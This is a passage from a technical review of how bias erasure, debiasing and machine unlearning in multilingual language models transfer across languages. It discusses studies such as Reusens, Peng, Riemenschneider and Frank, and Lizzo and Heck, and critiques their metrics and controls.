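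SentenceDebias did best, lowering the average bias score by 13%, compared with 1% for INLP. In absolute terms, 13% is a fall from 11.1 points to 9.6. The shares behind these scores show where transfer happened. This table gives the percentage of stereotypical choices before and after SentenceDebias fitted on English:

| Test language | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 → 49.2 | 44.2 → 45.0 | 60.0 → 59.2 |
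| French | 50.8 → 50.0 | 59.2 → 57.5 | 71.7 → 72.5 |
| German | 60.9 → 51.7 | 57.1 → 57.1 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Dutch | 56.3 → 49.6 | 65.8 → 65.0 | 80.8 → 79.2 |

Erasing the English gender direction removed most of the measured gender bias in German and Dutch. Measured race and religion bias hardly changed, even where the model was most biased.

The English row shows how noisy the score is. Every English share stayed the same or moved toward 50%, yet the published English bias score rose from 6.1 to 7.8. The score seems to be the distance from 50% within each sample of 40, averaged across samples, so deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Random choices would also give an average of about 6.1, which left almost no room for improvement.

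Of the four languages used to fit SentenceDebias, the test language itself gave the worst score in English, French and Dutch, and the best only in German. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to overcompensation, in which debiasing pushes a model past 50% toward the less stereotypical sentences. French SentenceDebias lowered the French gender share from 50.8% to 46.7%. Some of the margins between languages are only a few pairs, but the results differ from the probe experiments, where a language's own data always removed far more than another language's.

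Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, found that debiasing in English also transfers to non-European languages. They applied SentenceDebias to XLM-R using English data and reduced their bias score by 22% in English, 24% in Russian, 23% in Indonesian, 34% in Thai and 38% in Chinese. They suggest that languages share a bias subspace.

Their score is the average size of the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities, regardless of which sentence the model prefers. It therefore falls whenever an edit makes the model less sensitive to the swapped words, whether or not the edit reduces bias. It is odd that an English bias direction matters more in Chinese than in English. Deleting other directions with similar variance would show whether the effect has anything to do with bias.

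### Debiasing in a shared latent space

In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed that the model's representations of a sentence and its translations lie far apart, so they moved the representations into a new space where the languages overlap and debiased them there. Shao and colleagues' IMSAE instead deals with differences between languages by deleting more directions.

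They built this space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, using one encoder for all languages and a separate decoder for each. They trained it on 152,938 sentences from TED talks with translations in English, French, German and Dutch, representing each sentence by the average of its last-layer vectors in Aya-expanse-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The encoder compresses each vector to a code of 128 numbers. The English decoder has to reconstruct an English sentence's vector from its code, and the German decoder has to produce the vector of the German translation from the same code. Training does this in both directions for every pair of languages, which pushes translations toward the same code.

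Debiasing then takes four steps:

1. Encode a representation h to get a code z = E(h).
2. Apply INLP or SentenceDebias to the code, which multiplies it by a projection P.
3. Turn the result back into a vector of the original size with the decoder for the text's language: h′ = D(Pz).
4. Let the model compute its word probabilities from h′ instead of h.

The table shows the bias scores after debiasing with English data, averaged over gender, race and religion:

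| Test language | No debiasing | INLP, original space | INLP, latent space | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 13.61 | 7.50 | 11.39 | 10.00 |
| French | 16.94 | 15.28 | 10.56 | 16.11 | 9.44 |
| German | 11.39 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 11.67 | 6.94 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.67 | 5.83 | 16.11 | 7.78 |

In the original space, English INLP improves the score slightly in French but worsens it in German, and its average effect over the four languages is almost zero. In the latent space, both methods lower the score in every language, and INLP roughly halves the average. Peng and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they debiased with French, German or Dutch data.

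This is good evidence that the latent-space procedure changes the model's choices, including in languages whose data was not used for debiasing. Those languages were not strictly held out, though, because the autoencoder was trained on text in all four languages. Adding a fifth would require parallel text and a new decoder.

### Why this is no longer linear erasure

The latent-space method applies the projection to the codes instead of the model's own representations, and its encoder and decoder are nonlinear. Even if the projection makes the class means of the codes equal, the class means of the decoder's outputs can still differ.

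Suppose that after the projection, one coordinate of the code is −1 for half the women's sentences, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all the men's. Both means are 0, so a linear probe on the codes can't use this coordinate. Some steps in the decoder replace negative numbers with 0, which would turn the women's values into 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, and leave the men's at 0. A linear probe on the decoded vectors would then classify 75% of the sentences correctly.

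The method can also remove far more than a linear eraser would. It compresses Aya-expanse-8B's representations from thousands of coordinates to 128, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is lost along with the bias. The encoder also learned from sentence averages, but the model needs a separate vector for each token to predict words, and the paper doesn't explain how the method handles this difference.

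Peng and colleagues don't report a control that encodes and decodes the vectors without deleting anything. If that alone moved the scores toward 50%, much of the improvement would come from compression. They report that latent-space debiasing changed results on three English classification tasks by only 0.2% to 1.3%, so the decoded vectors probably keep much of their general information. But a loss of detail can change the probabilities of individual words without much effect on classification.

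### How much the scores can bear

Each score in the Peng table is based on 360 choices, so one changed choice moves it by about 0.28 points. English INLP in the original space improved French by a net six choices and worsened German by seven. These differences are too small to interpret. In the latent space, INLP improved French by 23 choices and German by 17, and all eight latent scores are below their starting points, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

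Peng and colleagues treat a score as significant only above 12.5 points, because a model choosing at random would pick the stereotypical sentence in more than 25 of 40 pairs less than 5% of the time. That threshold suits a single sample of 40 pairs, but the table's scores are averages over nine samples. If Peng and colleagues averaged as Reusens and colleagues did, random choices would give a score of about 6.3, and rarely one above about 9. Five of the eight latent scores are below 9, so they could come from a model without stereotypes or from one that can no longer distinguish the sentences.

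Peng and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which drops the control for common and rare words that Nangia and colleagues built into their score. One of their test pairs contrasts a marijuana entrepreneur called Greg with one called Cynthia, so a model's preference may only reflect which name is more common. The German version leaves out the marijuana, which carries most of the stereotype. It also follows both "Gregor" and "Magdalena" with a masculine phrase, *ein erfolgreicher Entrepreneur*, so a model could prefer the man's sentence because of its grammar.

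The stereotypes in the translated pairs are American. *SESGO* (2025), a Spanish-language test, found that adding stereotypes specific to Spanish-speaking cultures to the translated ones raised the absolute bias score of every model tested. An edit that looks successful on translated pairs may therefore miss local stereotypes. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) is a better basis for a new test. Its 12,000 items come from Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German, and its format keeps grammatical gender from revealing the expected answer.

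An average near neutral can also come from strong preferences in opposite directions. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, scored ten models, including Aya-expanse-8B, on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages. Every model's average stereotype score was lower in every other language than in English. But on individual items, the models' preferences were generally as far from neutral as in English. Translation changed which items scored high and which scored low. The correlation between an item's English and translated scores was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the English. The debiasing studies would be more convincing if they also reported how strongly the model still prefers one sentence within each pair.

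All four languages in the Reusens and Peng studies are European and fairly closely related, which should make transfer easier. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have since machine-translated CrowS-Pairs into Chinese and Japanese in *Multiple-Debias*, so transfer can now be tested on more distant languages.

### Why transfer looks better here than in probe tests

The model's output layer isn't retrained after an erasure, so the model can't adapt to the change as a probe trained afterward can. A stereotype score is therefore closer to the score of a probe trained before the erasure.

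In the earlier Gaussian example with a cosine of 0.777, a new French probe still reaches 94% accuracy after English erasure. The erasure also shortens the gap between women and men along the French direction by 0.777², or about 60%. If the model's output layer responds to gender along that direction, the effect of gender on the model's predictions could fall by more than half while gender remains easy to decode.

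A preference score can further exaggerate the effect of erasure because it counts only which sentence the model finds more probable. Suppose gender favours the stereotypical sentence by 1.0 in log probability, and a more common name favours the other sentence by 0.5. The model then prefers the stereotypical sentence by 0.5. If erasure cuts the gender effect to 0.4, the model prefers the other sentence by 0.1, and the pair counts as fully corrected although gender still affects the model. The score can also show overcompensation, because unrelated preferences decide more of the pairs once the gender effect shrinks.

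The choice of which layer to edit also matters. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish stereotyped answers from factual ones in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The probes performed best in the middle layers, but the last layer had the greatest estimated influence on the output. Deleting a direction only in the last layer, as Reusens and colleagues did, changes the layer with the most influence but leaves the middle layers intact.

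However, even effects on the output don't transfer reliably. Tumurchuluun and colleagues also switched off individual features found by sparse autoencoders and measured the change in stereotype scores in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the features had a similar effect in all three languages, and switching off a feature sometimes made the model more stereotyped.

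## Experiments that separate shared from language-specific structure

Nearly every model discussed so far learned from natural text, where nobody knows in advance which directions two languages should share. If erasing the English gender subspace leaves gender readable in French, the model may have learned gender separately in each language, or the two sets of biographies may differ in content. A cleaner test needs two languages whose meanings match exactly and whose vocabularies don't overlap.

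### Why natural text leaves the question open

Languages in a training corpus have many unplanned links, such as shared names, numerals and borrowed words, coverage of the same events, and web pages that show a text next to its translation. Any of these could pull the representations of two languages together, so a researcher who finds a common direction can't tell which link produced it. For instance, Körner and colleagues found shared noun meanings early in the training of a EuroLLM model, but the model's training data contained translated text throughout.

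In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four English–Finnish models with 1.4 billion parameters each, varying the share of translated sentence pairs in the training text from 0% to 5%. English and Finnish overlapped to about the same degree in the middle layers of all four models, so translation pairs can't be the only source of sharing. But even the model trained without pairs probably saw both halves of many translations, because 5% of every training set came from the translation collection to keep the topics comparable. Even in an untrained model, sentences were closer to their translations than to random sentences, perhaps because both versions contain the same names.

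*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that translation depends heavily on bilingual documents, which make up less than 2% of the data, while other cross-lingual tasks barely depend on them. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) reports that training on text that switches coherently between languages brings the representations of translated sentences closer together, while training on text with randomly swapped foreign words does not.

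### Two languages for the same arithmetic

Riemenschneider and Frank avoided all of these links by replacing text with arithmetic. Their two artificial languages describe addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 60 + 60 = 7. Each language has its own symbols for the numbers, the operation and the equals sign, and no training problem mixes the two languages. Each number has exactly one symbol in each language, so the correct correspondence between their number symbols is known.

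The model is a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional representations, and both languages use the same internal weights. It trains on 30% of the possible number pairs and is tested on the remaining 70%. Riemenschneider and Frank compared five kinds of training: addition alone, subtraction alone, addition with subtraction, addition with max (which picks the larger of two numbers), and addition taught twice under two names, as a control for extra practice. For each, they analysed 20 models that solved at least 98% of the unseen problems in every task and language.

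Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier shown that a network of this kind places numbers around several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Each circle takes up two directions, and in the bilingual models the answers vary along roughly eight to ten directions.

To find those directions and test them, the researchers took four steps:

1. For each answer from 0 to 112, average the representations at the equals sign over all training problems with that answer.
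2. Subtract the mean of these 113 vectors and find the eight directions along which they vary most. These span the language's answer subspace.
3. Measure the overlap of the two languages' subspaces as the average cosine between their directions, once these are matched as closely as possible. Identical subspaces score 1.
4. Delete one language's answer subspace from the other language's representations and let the model finish the problem.

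The deletion in step 4 is

x′ = x − BBᵀ(x − μ),

where the columns of B are the eight directions from the other language and μ is the mean representation of the language under test. It removes the variation along those directions but leaves the language's centre in place. This is the familiar erasure by projection, applied to a concept with 113 values and cut off after the eight strongest directions.

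| Training | Overlap of the two answer subspaces | Accuracy lost after deleting the other language's subspace | Cosine between matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.015 |
| Addition taught twice | 0.928 | 0.985 | 0.003 |
| Subtraction | 0.889 | 0.988 | −0.008 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.855 | 0.935 | 0.039 |
| Addition and max | 0.924 | 0.979 | 0.843 |

After addition alone, the two languages' subspaces overlap by 0.944, compared with 0.211 for two random subspaces. Deleting one language's subspace reduces accuracy in the other from about 100% to about 1%, the rate expected from guessing among 113 numbers. Yet the vectors for the same answer in the two languages have almost nothing in common.

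The controls rule out the dull explanations for the lost accuracy. These are the losses for two of the training conditions:

| Deleted subspace | Addition | Addition and max |
|---|---|---|
| The language's own | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| The other language's | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| From an independently trained model | 0.001 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.234 |

The result is very clean for models trained only on addition. Models that also learned max are more fragile, and deleting eight random directions lowers their performance by about 23 points on average. Riemenschneider and Frank also needed 72 training runs to get 20 of these models that met the 98% threshold, though most of the rejected ones missed it narrowly. The addition-only models took only 20 runs, so their result doesn't depend on selection.

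To test probe transfer, researchers trained a linear classifier on one language's representations to predict whether the answer was 0 or 1, then applied it to the other language. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training | Is the answer 0? | Is the answer 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Addition taught twice | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Subtraction | 84.3% | 50.2% |
| Addition and subtraction | 85.7% | 50.5% |
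| Addition and max | 75.9% | 73.5% |

When the whole network was trained along with the classifier, the models with max reached 77.8% and 77.2%, while addition alone stayed at chance. A mismatch between the languages' centres can't explain the failures, because cosines between matching answers are near zero even after centring each language.

### Same span, different positions

Two languages can share a subspace but represent the same concept at different points in it. For example, doubling every number on a five-hour clock keeps each sum correct: 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, because 6 wraps around to 1 and 8 to 3. A model can therefore represent each number in language B at the point it uses for that number's double in language A, and still add perfectly in both.

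| Number | Angle in language A | Angle in language B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 72° | 144° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 288° | −0.81 |
| 3 | 216° | 72° | −0.81 |
| 4 | 288° | 216° | 0.31 |

Both languages use the same circle, so deleting its plane removes the answer from both. But the cosines average exactly zero, and a probe trained to detect 1 in language A would detect 3 in language B.

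On the 113-hour clock, addition allows 12,656 such relabellings, from 112 multipliers and 113 shifts. Shifts are possible because the model has separate parameters for numbers in questions and numbers in answers. If all the question symbols shift by some amount, the answer symbols can shift by twice that amount and every sum still holds, so no answer is fixed, not even zero. In subtraction the shifts cancel. Since a − a is always 0, the answer zero is fixed, but the other numbers can still be relabelled. Max fixes every number, because doubling would change their order.

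Riemenschneider and Frank point out that trained networks don't have to follow any of these relabellings, but the results match the algebra closely. After training on subtraction alone, the cosine between the two languages' vectors for zero was 0.907, while the average cosine for the other 112 numbers was −0.016. They also tested networks in which each language had to use the same parameters for a number in questions and in answers, which rules out the shifts. With this constraint and training on addition alone, zero matched across languages in 35 of 40 cases, up from 1 in 40 without it.

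This is the reverse of the biographies result, where gender probes transferred and erasure didn't. The difference comes largely from the number of classes. Two gender classes can be arranged in almost no other way, whereas with 113 values two languages can use the same eight dimensions but place the classes in entirely different positions.

In the arithmetic half of this contrast, Riemenschneider and Frank show that both languages depend on the same directions, but not that deleting those directions makes the answers undecodable. They judged the deletion by the model's own answers and report no new probe fitted to what was left. An overlap of 0.944 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, and if all eight pairs of directions were off by that much, the differences between answers would keep a third of their original length. The output layer evidently can't use such a remainder, but a new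 probe might. Punglia and colleagues make a similar distinction for language identity, concluding that a subspace can be "a useful coordinate system without being a container for the feature".

### How far the arithmetic result reaches

The study's setting is far simpler than a language model's: a one-layer network learns only two languages that state exactly the same facts in the same proportions. The study proves that a probe can fail across languages without the subspaces being separate, but the evidence on how often this happens in large models is mixed.

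The closest test in a large model compares text with images rather than two languages. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, gave Gemma4-12B-it the same sums as typed text and as pictures. For each format they found a 22-dimensional subspace in which swapping coordinates between two problems swaps the model's answers. They then used one format's subspace on problems in the other format, taking all the coordinates from that second format, so the test measures only whether the directions coincide. For the same operation, this recovered 53.2% of the effect, where 0% means no better than a random subspace. Mapping the changes from one format's subspace to the other's with a fitted rotation and a change of scale recovered 91.4%. So the two formats arrange numbers in the same pattern, but in subspaces that only partly coincide. The toy models showed almost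 the opposite.

The circles also carry over to different degrees in the two models. The directions that best fit the circular pattern recovered 84% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma.

Vocabulary seems to matter more in language models than in the toy setting. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) found that a grammatical preference learned in one language carried over to another when the two shared vocabulary. The transfer almost vanished when they didn't, even when both languages were English. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used two copies of English with entirely separate tokens. Every relation that holds in one copy holds in the other, so on the arithmetic account these relations should be more than enough to determine which words correspond. But knowledge stayed largely in the copy where the model had learned it.

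This suggests that a network can fail to use a correspondence even when its training data determine it. It doesn't refute Riemenschneider and Frank, who argue only that relations remove an obstacle to alignment and list shared words and translations as more direct sources of alignment.

By contrast, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) found similar structure in separately trained models, each of which had learned a single language from unrelated text. One rotation, fitted on translated sentences, maps the representations of one model onto those of another. The fit improved with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. Natural text evidently contains enough structure for different languages to produce a similar geometry. But erasure doesn't apply a rotation first, so if two languages inside one model had the same geometry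 in different orientations, erasing a concept in one would fail to remove it from the other, as it would with a parallel encoding.

### Shared and language-specific weights in unlearning

Another way to separate the two kinds of structure is to look for them in a model's weights. Researchers on machine unlearning try to make a trained model forget particular information without retraining it from scratch, and they face the same problem of transfer between languages.

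*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. A model first learns the facts and then has to forget those about a tenth of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them from other data. Lizzo and Heck translated the benchmark into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added Latin-alphabet versions of the Hindi and Chinese. For a later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples per version and passed 93% to 99% of them, so translation errors are unlikely to explain much of the results.

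The score is a p-value from a test that compares the model's answers with those of a model that never learned the facts. Lizzo and Heck count anything above 0.1 as forgotten. That is a lenient standard, since it means only that the test found no clear difference. Of the methods they compared, only UNLEARN met it across languages. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, had introduced this method two years earlier. It has three steps:

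1. Start from random weights and train one layer at a time on the material to forget. This gives a low-rank matrix T for each layer.
2. Do the same for related material that the model should keep, and remove from T whatever lies along the directions of the related matrices. Call the result T′.
3. Subtract it from the original weights: W′ = W − T′.

The second step protects related skills. When Lizzo and Heck removed a benchmark of maths word problems from Llama 2 70B without this step, accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 99% to 63%. With the step, it fell only to 96%.

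These are the scores for Llama 3 after forgetting in one language:

| Forgotten in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi, Latin alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| Hindi, Latin alphabet | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.187 |

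Forgetting spread among the three European languages but mostly did not spread between them and Hindi in its own script. It spread better when Hindi was written in the Latin alphabet, so part of the barrier is the script and the tokens that come with it. Forgetting in several languages at once usually spread better to a left-out language than forgetting in one. Lizzo and Heck report this for every left-out language, but their table shows an exception in the model Aya 23, where Spanish scored 0.165 after joint forgetting and 0.248 after forgetting in English alone.

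They then used the second step of UNLEARN to split the languages' weight matrices into a part they all share and a residual for each language, perpendicular to the shared part. Subtracting the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language while it kept most of its general ability. Subtracting one language's residual made it forget the facts in that language and modestly reduced its general ability there, with almost no effect on the other languages.

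Lizzo and Heck take this as causal evidence for a common store of meaning with small language-specific additions. The selectivity of the residuals is the most convincing result, since general damage to the model would have shown up in all the languages. However, they describe no control that subtracts random weights of the same size. That control matters most for the shared part, because damage to recall of all recently learned facts would also look like forgetting in every language.

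### How subtracting weights differs from erasing a concept

In the biographies, gender could still be read as long as at least one direction carried it. In the unlearning study, the model stopped answering after losing either the shared part or the residual, so it apparently needed both. The results differ because the two operations remove different things and researchers test their effects differently.

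Suppose a layer's weight matrix W includes the term uvᵀ, where the direction v represents a question about some author and the direction u represents the answer. When the input contains v, this term adds u to the output. Unlearning subtracts uvᵀ from W, so the question no longer produces u through this term, but another layer or a differently worded question still can. Erasure projects u out of the representations, which removes it regardless of what produced it, along with anything else the model represented in that direction.

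The example also suggests why script matters. If the direction representing a Hindi question only partly overlaps with v, subtracting the English association leaves some of the Hindi one in place, even though both lead to the same answer.

Subtracting weights also lacks linear erasure's guarantee against linear probes, and a fact such as one author's birthplace has no classes whose means could be equalised. The unlearning scores, like stereotype scores, therefore measure a model's outputs and do not show what a new probe could find in its representations.

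*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), which studied other unlearning methods, found that forgetting is mostly specific to one language, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts about fictional authors in a single language, then trained it to refuse questions about some of those authors. The refusals transferred unevenly to other languages, and often the facts themselves hadn't transferred before unlearning. After learning in English, the model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. A low score in a second language after unlearning may therefore mean that the model had never learned many of the facts in that language.

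They also compared the model's representations before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers, where languages overlap most, had barely changed. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn a result into words. Adding a single direction to the representations while the model ran restored about 50% of the forgotten facts in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma2-9B.
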